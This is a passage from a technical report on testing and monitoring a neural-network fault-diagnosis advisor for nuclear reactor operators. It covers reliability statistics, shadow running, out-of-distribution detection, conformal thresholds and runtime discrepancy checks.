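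Evaluators can avoid testing the advisor on near-copies of its training runs by assigning each accident entirely to either training or testing. Twenty runs of the same leak that differ only in random noise should count as one accident. Excluding a complete condition from training, such as every leak at low power, makes the test harder and more informative.

Information from the test plant can also leak in through data preparation and training. Engineers normally rescale each signal using its average and spread, choose model settings such as the number of units, and stop training when the score on spare data stops improving. If records from the test plant influence any of these steps, the test score is too high. *Beyond Accuracy*, a comparison of fault-diagnosis methods on three simulated rocket engines, sets a good standard. It trained on one engine and tested on another, covering all six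 train-test pairings, and used no samples from the test engine for scaling, training, tuning or deciding when to stop.

Keeping the training and test accidents separate does not expose errors in the simulator, because both sets share them. Suppose radiation reaches the exhaust monitor in 20 seconds in the simulator but takes three minutes at the plant. The network learns from the simulated records that a falling level without radiation after 30 seconds means a letdown line leak. It would pass every simulator test but misdiagnose a real tube leak for the first few minutes. A second simulator would reveal the error only if its makers had modelled the radiation independently.

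NAMAC's evaluation is exposed to this problem because its coverage study took the simulator's output as the truth. Wang, Dinh and Lin (2024), in *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system*, rate the simulator's validation "low". Developers had compared the simulator with only two experiments at the reactor. It matched the main steady values and the general trends but missed some temperature peaks, and the comparison did not include the peak fuel temperature, which is the quantity the network estimates.

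They also arrive at a 70% belief that NAMAC can give correct recommendations. They converted ratings of high, medium and low into 100%, 70% and 20% by judgement and took weighted averages, so the 70% is not a success rate. The adequacy of the training data comes to just 45%, and the total is higher partly because they assume that the system's structure is fully adequate.

### Replaying recorded events

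Recordings from the plant are the best protection against shared errors. In a replay, engineers feed the advisor a recorded event at its original speed, giving it only the readings that were available at each moment. Even a minor event can show whether signals arrive with the delays and noise that the simulator assumed.

Engineers should be careful when testing an advisor on archived plant data. Many plant computers save a value only when it has changed by a set amount, so an archived signal can look smoother than the live one. The archive also includes the effects of the crew's actions. If operators isolated a steam generator four minutes into a tube leak, its steam flow drops to zero, and an advisor could identify the leak from that drop. That answer should not count, because the crew already knew about the leak. Engineers should score only the answers given before the crew's first action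 that points to a particular diagnosis.

The replay should also include recordings of planned power changes, pump changeovers and instrument tests. Plants have plenty of these, and the advisor should not report a fault during any of them.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the advisor runs on live plant data, but the operators cannot see its advice. This exposes problems that do not show up in archived data, such as late signals, a mislabelled cable or a computer that takes nine seconds to respond. It also covers operating conditions that nobody thought to select for testing. Ideally, it would last a whole fuel cycle, often 18 months to two years, because the reactor's response changes as the fuel burns.

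Shadow running is a strong test for nuisance advice. Suppose alarms sound on 1,000 occasions in a year, and two of these are among the advisor's 12 events. If the advisor wrongly names an event on 2% of the other occasions, it gives about 20 false diagnoses a year, ten for each real event. A crew could soon stop looking at the panel, even though the advisor is right on 98% of ordinary alarms.

It is a weak test for missed events, because two real events in a year provide almost no evidence of how often the advisor misses each of 12 kinds of fault. The next section calculates how many events would be needed.

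The advice has to stay hidden from operators for the comparison to work. If they see it, they may act on it, which changes the readings and makes it impossible to tell what they would have concluded alone. Engineers should determine the true cause of each event before they look at the advisor's log. They should also freeze the software, since a version retrained in month six has no record from months one to five. The owner also needs a rule for when an engineer reading the log sees a credible warning that the crew have missed. The rule has to put safety first, even though acting on the warning spoils that event as a test.

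### What to measure and when to accept

As in the completeness tests, results should appear separately for each event. Here is an invented set of 1,000 scenarios for the example advisor.

| Event | Scenarios | Correct | "Unknown" | Wrong event named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube leak | 20 | 9 | 3 | 8, all as letdown line leak |
| Letdown line leak | 60 | 58 | 1 | 1 |
| The other ten events | 920 | 913 | 4 | 3 |
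| All | 1,000 | 980 | 8 | 12 |

The advisor's average accuracy is 98%, but it misses 11 of 20 tube leaks and would send the crew to the wrong procedure in eight of them. Weighting the 12 events equally does little to reveal this problem, because the average is still about 94.5%.

False diagnoses need to be counted separately for each diagnosis the advisor displayed. Assuming none of the other ten events were mistaken for a letdown line leak, the advisor named that leak 66 times and was wrong eight times, or 12%. But the scenarios contained three times as many letdown leaks as tube leaks. If the two were equally common at the plant, about 29% of the "letdown line leak" messages would be wrong. Reporting only the 12% is therefore insufficient, because the error rate depends on the mix of scenarios.

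The average time to a correct answer can mislead because it leaves out every tube leak that the advisor never recognised. A better measure is the share of all cases in which the advisor gives a correct and steady answer by a deadline, such as the moment when crews usually open a procedure. An answer that flips between two events every few seconds should not count.

Calibration is how closely the advisor's scores match its success rate. If it gave 50 diagnoses with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and only 35 were right, its success rate was 70% and the scores were too high. Testers should also check calibration for each type of event, because the overall results can look good even if, for one type in eleven, diagnoses scored 0.8 are right little more than half the time.

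The owner should write down the required figures for each event before anyone sees the results. NUREG/CR-6316 would accept software whose results show "reasonably close agreement" with the data source, accept it conditionally if differences need explanation, and reject it if nobody can explain them. Those criteria are too loose for a learned advisor, since engineers can usually think of an explanation for an odd result afterwards.

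An owner can also accept only part of what the makers claim, but switching off a failed diagnosis may not be enough. If the owner accepted the advisor for 11 events and switched off the tube leak diagnosis, which failed, the eight tube leaks in the results above would still appear on the panel as letdown line leaks. To remove the danger, the owner would also have to withhold the letdown line leak diagnosis, or display it only when the monitor in the neighbouring building reads high.

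## How many tests support a reliability claim

A year of shadow running at one reactor yields about two real demands, while a simulator can generate thousands. A short calculation shows how well either number of demands would support a claim such as "the advisor fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000".

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the advisor fails on each demand with probability p, and the result of one demand has no bearing on the next. It passes one demand with probability 1 − p and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, it would pass 100 in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 clean demands are weak evidence that p is any lower. It would pass 2,995 in a row just under 5% of the time, and an advisor with a higher p would do so even less often. Testers who see 2,995 clean demands can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that p is below 0.001. In general,

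confidence = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

| Claim: fewer failures than | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence | Reactor-years for 95%, at two events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | 15 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 15,000 |

At two events a year each, the 94 American reactors would together reach 2,995 demands in about 16 years. That total would count only if all the reactors ran the same version of the advisor throughout and the differences between the plants didn't matter.

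The 95% means that a test of this length would wrongly pass an advisor with p = 0.001 about one time in 20. The chance that this particular advisor is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the engineers knew beforehand.

The test can also reject a good advisor. An advisor that fails on one demand in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed failure rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 demands. Testers can allow one failure if they decide beforehand to run about 4,740 demands.

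They also have to define a failure. If only wrong names count, an advisor that answers "unknown" to everything will pass, so missing answers need their own limit. Each type of event needs its own limit too. If 2% of the 2,995 demands are tube leaks, handling all 60 without a failure supports a claim of only about one failure in 20 for tube leaks.

Some advisors don't need an error rate as low as one in 1,000. In the earlier comparison of crews with and without the advisor, an advisor that was wrong in fewer than 0.7% of events helped even if crews followed every wrong answer. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take 427 demands without a wrong answer, which is still more than 200 years of events at one reactor.

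### What simulated demands are worth

At ten minutes a run, a simulator can produce 2,995 demands in three weeks. But the formula assumes that testers draw them at random from the demands the plant will face. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that engineers cannot carry a reliability figure from one setting to another. They add that some companies have managed representative testing and that later use confirmed those companies' predictions.

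Suppose the exhaust monitor is not working during 2% of real tube leaks, and the simulator never produces that combination. The example advisor could pass a million simulated tube leaks and still fail on one real leak in 50. Engineers therefore have to estimate how often each event, leak size, power level and instrument fault occurs at the plant, and draw test scenarios in those proportions. They can run rare conditions more often than they occur if they weight the results to correct for it. The estimates will be worst for these rare conditions, because the plant has few records of them.

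Engineers hand-pick scenarios for a plant evaluation to find faults, as with the 180 planned runs that cover pairs of conditions. A clean pass on deliberately hard cases is encouraging, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate. There are also too few scenarios to support a strong reliability claim. Most of the nuclear validations in SAIC's survey used 10 to 70, and even 70 clean runs drawn at random would support a claim no stronger than about one failure in 24 runs.

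Near-copies inflate the count. Take 3,000 runs made up of 30 different leaks, each repeated 100 times with different random noise. An advisor that gets one version of a leak right will probably get the other 99 right as well. Statisticians who survey people in groups, such as households, correct for this roughly as follows:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of copies in each group, and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 275 independent runs. With ρ = 1 they count as 30, enough to support a claimed failure rate of about one in ten. Tests with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because their results don't vary. The safest course is to count each distinct accident once, as in the plant evaluation. No number of runs can reveal an error in the simulator's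 physics, because all of them share it.

### The limits of testing, as two papers set them out in 1993

A claim of one failure in 1,000 is modest by aviation standards. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers programs that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

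Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data from one program. The trend implied that its programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for systems that rarely have to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a month needs only 16 days. The example advisor reads its signals continuously, but a demand comes only twice a year, so it is closer to the second case. Butler and Finelli caution that programs with infrequent inputs usually take longer to run, and that testers must also judge each answer. Judging is easy when testers simulate a single fault, because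 they chose it, but when they simulate two at once they may disagree about whether "unknown" was the right answer.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability that a program runs for a further t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If test results are the only evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after the same test, an observer must have been nearly convinced of that reliability before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini insist that such a belief needs a scientific basis.

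### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines test results with a prior, a belief held before the tests. A full prior gives a probability for every possible value of p, which few engineers could honestly supply. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that p is at most 0.001". The method then uses whichever prior gives the worst result among all those that agree with the statement.

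For the example advisor, the worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly p = 0.001, with no credit for the chance that the advisor is better than that. The other 10% goes to a single higher value. Before any tests that value is 1, an advisor that always fails, so the chance of failure on the first demand could be as high as

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10

After 100 clean demands, a value of 1 is impossible, because such an advisor would have failed at once. The most damaging value is now about 0.0113. It is high enough to matter, yet low enough for an advisor to survive 100 demands 32% of the time. An advisor with p = 0.001 survives them 90% of the time. These survival rates turn the original odds of 90 to 10 into about 96 to 4, and the chance of failure on the next demand is at most

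0.962 × 0.001 + 0.038 × 0.0113 ≈ 0.0014

| Clean demands | Worst-case chance of failure next time, if 90% sure beforehand | If 50% sure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 37 |
| 100 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 780 |

These figures look much better than those from the zero-failure rule, under which 100 demands without a failure support a claim of only one failure in 34 demands at 95% confidence. Part of the gap comes from comparing an average with a confidence limit, but most of it comes from the prior. An owner who uses the method therefore has to justify the 90%.

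One possible basis is the development method's track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all n of its previous products, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would give 92%. But showing that each of those ten advisors was a success would have taken thousands of tests, and no maker of control-room advisors is likely to have such a record. Proofs and plant-specific evaluation can also support the belief, but any test that helped to justify the 90% cannot also count among the 100 clean demands.

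### Doubt about the claim itself

More analysis can shrink the remaining 10% but never remove it. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (2025), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue that this is true of every claim of extreme safety. Such claims occasionally prove wrong in operation, even after a thorough approval process, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The analysts may have missed a hazard, relied on a false assumption or made a mistake in the argument.

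This doubt dominates the risk early in a system's life. In an example from their 2024 paper, assessors are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and sure that it is no worse than one in 1,000 if they are mistaken. The bound on the chance of an accident is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Showing with the same 99% confidence that the system fails only once in a trillion demands would make almost no difference.

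The 99% and the one in 1,000 will often be guesses, but leaving the doubt out of the calculation amounts to guessing that it is zero. To get better figures, Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Learned advisors don't yet have a history of such claims to study.

They also recommend introducing new systems in small numbers and watching them closely, including for near misses, because failure-free operation gradually lowers the bound. An assessor who is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 needs 1,000 failure-free demands before the bound falls to one in 10,000. An airliner type can make 1,000 flights within months of entering service, but a reactor's advisor that faces two demands a year would take 500 years to reach 1,000 demands.

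Fall-back claims are more useful for a reactor. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) notes that safety analyses often contain evidence for a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. This evidence would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right. Suppose separate evidence convinces the owner of the example advisor that it fails on no more than one demand in 20, even if the main claim is wrong. The bound on the probability of failure on the first demand then drops from one in ten to about one in 170 (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05). After about 20 demands without a failure, which take ten years at a reactor, the fall-back claim stops helping because the results alone have ruled out almost as much.

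### What retraining does to earlier results

After a failed test, engineers will want to add training records and retrain the network. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount even in ordinary software, and that confidence returns only after the repaired program has run for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining changes every weight, so the owner should treat the new version as a new program and count its failure-free demands from zero.

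Engineers can replay thousands of stored simulator runs through the new version within minutes. The results support a reliability claim only if neither those runs nor near-copies of them influenced the retraining, so new randomly drawn runs are better.

Repeated attempts weaken the result even when each test uses newly drawn demands. An advisor with p = 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 2,995 demands. If engineers keep retraining it but p stays at 0.001, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 versions will pass. The test report should therefore include the versions that failed, and the owner should require a longer test after each attempt.

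Some of the old credit can survive through a comparison of the two versions. The new version can fail only where the old one fails or where the two disagree, so

p(new) ≤ p(old) + d

where d is the probability that they disagree on a demand. If the old version passed 2,995 demands, and the two versions then agree on another 2,995, the new version fails on fewer than two demands in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence. This doesn't save any demands, but nobody needs to know the right answers for the second set. It works only for small updates, since a version that corrects many mistakes will disagree with the old one often. (The rules for approving an update belong to the assurance case.)

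### Claiming less from the advisor

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest reliability claims. An owner can work within this limit by claiming, say, one failure in 100 demands for the advisor, which takes 299 test demands without a failure, and relying on other equipment for the remaining reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour this approach. They want designers to trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler safeguards that engineers can fully understand. They concede that this is hard for a self-driving car, whose safeguards may themselves need machine learning to recognise other vehicles. It is easier for a reactor, because conventional instruments already measure its pressures and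 levels.

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the rate at which both fail only if they fail independently. In that case, an advisor that fails on one demand in 100 and automatic protection that fails on one in 1,000 would both fail on one in 100,000. Butler and Finelli show how much depends on this assumption. If three versions of a program take a majority vote, and each fails independently once in a million runs, a majority fails only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that applies to any pair of safeguards. An input that one fails on is probably a hard input, so the other is more likely to fail on it too.

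The rate at which both systems fail together is the advisor's failure rate multiplied by the protection's failure rate on the demands that the advisor gets wrong. If the advisor fails once in 100 demands, and the protection fails on one in 50 of those rather than one in 1,000, both fail once in 5,000 demands. That is 20 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would suggest. A trip circuit with its own pressure sensors would be much better protection than a second neural network trained on the same simulator, because the circuit depends on neither the training data nor the exhaust monitor.

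Automatic protection also has to prevent the harm that wrong advice would cause. A trip does not isolate a leaking steam generator. Where the crew must isolate it by hand, their judgement is the only protection against a wrong diagnosis, and the advisor may already have influenced that judgement.

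## Monitoring the advisor while it runs

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the advisor's inputs or outputs during operation. It can flag or withhold an answer, which stops some wrong advice before it reaches the crew. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes common standards for European space projects, recommends enclosing learned software in a "safety cage" of such checks, but it does not cover the most critical category of software. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes an aerospace design that goes further and hands control to a simpler, verified program when the learned one nears the edge of its safe range. A control room has no such program to take over, so if the monitor withholds advice, the crew go back to their alarms, displays and procedures.

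### One answer on its way to the crew

In the earlier case of a steam generator tube leak with a dead condenser exhaust monitor, the example advisor gives the letdown line leak a score of 0.78. The table shows invented results for that answer at each check in a typical chain.

| Step | What the monitor checks | Result for this leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor validity | Each of the 40 signals | Pass: the exhaust monitor's detector is dead, but its electronics still produce a flickering, normal-looking reading |
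| Out-of-distribution test | Whether the readings resemble the training records | Pass: nearly all of them match an ordinary letdown line leak |
| Advisor's uncertainty | The score, and whether retrained copies of the network agree | Pass: 0.78 is above the threshold of 0.7, and nine of ten copies agree |
| Output check | Whether the diagnosis fits the physics | Fail: the monitor in the neighbouring building reads normal |
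| Display | Whether to show, flag or withhold the answer | Withhold the procedure and name the missing symptom |

A simple program can reject readings outside an instrument's range or compare instruments that measure the same thing. Frozen readings are harder to spot, but radiation monitors count random decays, so a healthy monitor's counts should vary. If it averages 100 counts per interval, the chance of five identical counts in a row is about one in a million. This test would expose a frozen monitor but not the flickering one in the table. Engineers also have to decide what the network receives in place of a rejected signal. An estimate calculated from the other 39 signals keeps the advisor running but adds no new evidence about radiation.

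The output check has to allow time for a fault's effects to reach the sensors. If radiation from a letdown line leak takes two minutes to reach the building monitor, a normal reading during those two minutes is no evidence against the diagnosis. The panel could mark the diagnosis as provisional until the two minutes have passed.

After the monitor withholds the procedure, the crew compare the readings with the entry conditions themselves. They can ask the shift technical advisor for a second opinion and have a chemist test the steam generators' water for radioactivity. If the plant's condition worsens, automatic protection can trip the reactor, and the crew can use emergency procedures that focus on keeping the fuel cool and don't require an exact diagnosis.

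### Distance and reconstruction scores

The example advisor's own scores are a poor test of whether readings are unfamiliar. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, says developers commonly rejected inputs with low scores because they assumed unknown inputs would score low. But far from the training records, the network's totals and the gaps between them tend to grow with distance. If the totals for the two leading events differ by 2 and the rest are negligible, the top score is 0.88. Readings twice as far out might double the gap to 4, which would raise the top score to 0.98, so the advisor would give the less familiar readings a higher score.

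Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) argued that a diagnostic program for reactors should output "don't know" for any transient (a disturbance that changes the plant's readings over time) missing from its stored knowledge. A layered network like the example advisor cannot do this reliably, because it has no measure of how close new readings are to its training records. Their 1994 paper, *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ or some networks don't know that they don't know*, made the same point.

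Their 1995 classifier was a probabilistic neural network. In its usual form, this keeps the training records and puts a bell-shaped curve around each. If an event has n records, and dᵢ is the distance from the new readings to record i, the support for that event is

support = (1/n) × [exp(−d₁²/2s²) + … + exp(−dₙ²/2s²)]

where s sets the width of the curves. A record one width away contributes 0.61 to the sum, and one five widths away contributes 0.000004. If the support for every event is tiny, the program answers "don't know". Bartal and colleagues demonstrated the classifier on simulator data for San Onofre Unit 1, a 436-megawatt pressurized water reactor. They also combined its successive answers during a transient, which made it more accurate and more consistent. The nearest training record can help explain a diagnosis, since operators can look at the earlier case. Nine years later, Embrechts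 and Benedek (2004), in *Hybrid identification of nuclear power plant transients with artificial neural networks*, still described transients of the "don't know" type as especially challenging.

A good distance measure has to account for signals that move together. Wang and colleagues decided against checking each of NAMAC's signals against its training range, because every signal can be within range while the combination is physically impossible. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure, accounts for such combinations by using the correlations between signals. Suppose two pressure readings have a correlation of 0.95. If both are one standard deviation high, their distance from the average is about 1. If one is high and the other low by the same amount, the distance is about 6.3.

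Engineers then need a rule for when the advisor should answer "unknown". *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), a paper on diagnosing bearing faults, uses two. The first rejects a reading more than three standard deviations from the nearest known fault. The second rejects a reading if its distance to the nearest fault is more than 0.3 times its distance to the second nearest, because such a reading lies between the two. If a reading is at distance 2 from a letdown line leak and distance 5 from a tube leak, the ratio is 0.4, so the answer under the second rule would be "unknown".

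A reconstruction score uses a second network, an autoencoder, that compresses the 40 readings into a few numbers and rebuilds all 40 from them. Engineers train it on familiar events, so it learns how the signals normally move together and usually rebuilds unfamiliar combinations badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt readings. This average can hide a single bad signal. If each squared difference is normally about 1, one signal off by three times its usual error raises the average only from 1.0 to 1.2, which is within ordinary scatter. The monitor should therefore also check the largest difference.

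### Ensembles

The example advisor's monitor could check for disagreement among ten versions of the network, as in the evaluation of NAMAC's data coverage. If seven score the letdown line leak at 0.9 and three score it at 0.1, the average is 0.66 and the panel shows "unknown".

Running ten small networks takes little computation. For large networks, switching off units at random in a single network takes less computation than running several, but Wang and colleagues warn that this can greatly underestimate the uncertainty. An older approach estimates the error of a diagnosis directly. The 1996 paper *Nuclear power plant fault diagnosis using neural networks* reported that such an estimate was a useful measure of whether a diagnosis was valid.

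### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

All these methods produce a score, and someone must choose the score at which the monitor withholds advice. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from the false-alarm rate that the owner will accept. Engineers collect calibration cases, which are events inside the operating domain that played no part in training, and calculate a score for each. With m cases and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

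k = (m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For 99 calibration cases and a 5% error rate, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If a new event comes from the same source as those cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the last five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

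That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With only 99 cases, there is about a one-in-20 chance that the threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 9%. Very low targets also require more cases. For a 1% target, the engineers need at least 99, because with fewer, k is larger than m and there is no score to use as the threshold.

The guarantee also applies to events overall, not to each kind of event. If one event in 20 is a tube leak, the monitor could reject every tube leak and still meet a 5% target. A separate threshold for each kind would prevent this, but would need at least 19 calibration cases per kind, or 228 for the example advisor's 12 kinds. The guarantee doesn't cover the detection of unknown events either, because a monitor that rejected 5% of events at random would satisfy it.

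### Results on unknown reactor accidents

Recent nuclear work often treats the problem as open-set recognition, in which a classifier must sort known events and reject unknown ones. *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models* (Kim, Chae and Koo, 2024) applies it to diagnosing reactor events. *An intelligent fault detection method for PWR-type nuclear power plants* (Arshad, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for feedwater heaters that detects both known and unknown faults and tells them apart.

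*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) reports both detection and false-alarm rates for SCOPE, a system that combines a distance score with conformal prediction. Its network was trained on four kinds of simulated accident: loss of coolant, steam generator tube rupture, main steam line break and feedwater line break. SCOPE examines about five minutes of readings at a time and uses the outputs of the network's inner layers to measure their distance from the fifth-nearest training example. An accident's score is the largest distance measured during it, so the 5% target applies to the whole accident, however many times SCOPE checks it.

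With 142 calibration accidents, SCOPE wrongly rejected 3.8% of the known test accidents, against a target of 5%. The table shows how many unknown accidents it caught. For the last two rows, the study removed one of the four known kinds of accident from training and tested SCOPE on that kind.

| Accident missing from training | Caught |
|---|---|
| Control rod withdrawal, control rod insertion, load rejection, letdown line break | About 100% of each |
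| Moderator dilution | 8.8% |
| Loss of coolant, tube rupture or feedwater line break | About 100% of each |
| Main steam line break | 36% |

In a moderator dilution, water without enough neutron-absorbing boron enters the reactor, and the reactor's power slowly rises. SCOPE missed most dilutions because the readings changed so slowly. Its 8.8% detection rate for dilutions is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 19.7 percentage points. A spread that large is possible only if one run detected about 44% of the dilutions and the other four detected almost none. Retraining can change what a monitor detects, even when the data and method stay the same. SCOPE probably missed steam line breaks because they resemble the accidents still in its training data.

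The near-perfect results may somewhat overstate SCOPE's performance. An earlier version combined several scores and caught only 13% of letdown line breaks. The researchers chose the distance score after comparing the options on the unknown accidents, so these were no longer a fully independent test. SCOPE also needs almost five minutes of readings before it can produce a result, which is too slow if the reactor will trip in four minutes.

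Tightening the false-alarm target to 1% lowered SCOPE's detection rate for unknown accidents to 63%. With a safety margin added to that target, the 142 calibration accidents were too few to set a threshold, so SCOPE never rejected anything.

Research on image classifiers shows that high detection rates are not guaranteed. *TriScore* (2026) tested how well detectors spot images from categories missing from the training data. With one type of error held to 5%, the better detectors still made the other type about half the time, averaged over four image datasets.

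### Checking advice against a physics model

A discrepancy check compares the plant's readings with predicted ones. For the example advisor, a simulator could calculate the readings that the diagnosed letdown line leak should produce. Suppose the building monitor should read 8 units above normal, with an instrument error of 1, but is reading normal. The discrepancy is eight times the instrument error, which is too large to ignore. A simulated tube leak would not fit either, because the exhaust monitor should then be high and is not. The check therefore casts doubt on the diagnosis without identifying the real leak, and a water sample could identify it.

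One of NAMAC's networks forecasts how the peak fuel temperature and the reactor's power will respond to the recommended action. Wang and colleagues describe a discrepancy checker that compares this forecast with the reactor's state at set times after the recommendation. If either difference exceeds its limit, the checker issues a command to shut the reactor down. It does the same if the coverage check finds that the temperature network is operating outside its training data. An earlier version of the checker averaged the differences over time. This one uses only the differences at the time of each check, which shows a sudden departure more clearly but is more sensitive to noise.

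The comparison is only partly independent, because sensors measure the reactor's power but a second network estimates the fuel temperature. If both networks learned from the same simulator, an error in the simulator could affect the forecast and the estimate equally, and the checker would detect no difference. The limits also need care, since a limit of 10% would allow an error of 60 °C at a normal temperature of 600 °C.

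Shutting down may be a reasonable fallback for a prototype on a simulator. At a commercial plant, every false alarm would cause a shutdown, which is a disturbance the crew must manage.

*Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* explores using a generative language model as the checker, which would alert operators to situations outside NAMAC's scope. The owner would then have to validate a second learned system before relying on it to check the first.

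### Most alarms will be false

Suppose 1% of events lie outside the operating domain, and the monitor catches 90% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. In 10,000 events, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 events outside the domain | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 events inside the domain | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the chance that an event is outside the domain from one in 100 to about one in 940. With SCOPE's rates of roughly 83% detection and 3.8% false alarms, 18% of alarms would be correct.

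A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more unknown events. Wang and colleagues choose between thresholds by giving each kind of mistake a cost:

total cost = (cost of a miss × misses) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarms)

Suppose a higher threshold would catch 60% of the events outside the domain and raise false alarms on 1% of those inside it. In 10,000 events, it would miss 40 instead of 10 and raise 99 false alarms instead of 495. The lower threshold would catch 30 more events but raise 396 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about 13 times as harmful as a false alarm.

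At two events a year, a rate of 585 alarms per 10,000 events would mean about one alarm every nine years at one reactor. A monitor that also runs between events will raise many more. A 1% chance of a false alarm each minute gives about 14 a day (1,440 × 0.01), possibly in clusters because readings a minute apart are similar. Reducing this to one a month would require a chance of about one in 43,000 per minute.

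Adding checks also adds false alarms. Four checks that each reject 1% of good answers could together reject up to 4%. Engineers should therefore set the false-alarm limit for the whole chain and test the checks together.

### Slow drift

A sensor can drift so slowly that no single reading looks wrong, like the building monitor in the plant evaluation. A cumulative sum can find such a drift by adding up small differences. Let r be the daily average difference between the monitor's reading and its expected value, divided by the usual day-to-day variation. Each day, the program calculates

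S = max(0, yesterday's S + r − 0.25)

and raises an alarm when S passes 8. If the monitor reads half a unit too high, S grows by about 0.25 a day and passes 8 after about a month. Without drift, S keeps falling back towards zero, and a false alarm comes about once in two years if the daily differences are independent and follow a normal bell curve. But across all 40 signals that makes one every 18 days or so. Raising the limit to 14 reduces this to about one a year, but the program then takes nearly two months to find the drift.

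Drift also undermines conformal prediction, because new events no longer come from the same source as the calibration cases. The SCOPE study names sensor drift, recalibrated instruments and plant ageing as possible causes, and recommends resetting the threshold regularly with recent examples of known accidents from the plant. A reactor with two abnormal events a year will have few such examples, so most will have to come from an updated simulator. Engineers should also find the cause of a drift before resetting anything, since a threshold calculated from drifted readings would accept the drift as normal. (Revalidating the advisor after drift belongs to the assurance case.)

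### Falsified readings

An attacker who breaks into the plant's data network could hide a leak by replaying a recording of normal operation. Out-of-distribution tests are weak against this because the replayed readings are real and resemble the training data. A change to one signal is easier to detect because that signal has to agree with the other 39. An attacker with a good model of the plant could falsify all 40 consistently and pass the physics check as well.

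Protection therefore has to come from outside the suspect data. Engineers can wire a few instruments separately from the advisor's network and compare their readings with those the advisor receives. They can also make a small, harmless change to a flow and check whether the signals respond, since a simple recording would not. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), on computer models that track real equipment, treats the integrity of sensor data as key to judging whether such a model is fit for its purpose.

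### Shared blind spots and plausible errors

Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a model's own confidence cannot replace an independent check, because it "shares every blind spot of the model it is judging". Their company has an interest in this argument because it builds systems with independent checks, but the example of the dead exhaust monitor supports them. If all ten networks in an ensemble learned from the same 500 tube leaks, all recorded with a working monitor, they could easily agree on the wrong diagnosis when the monitor is dead.

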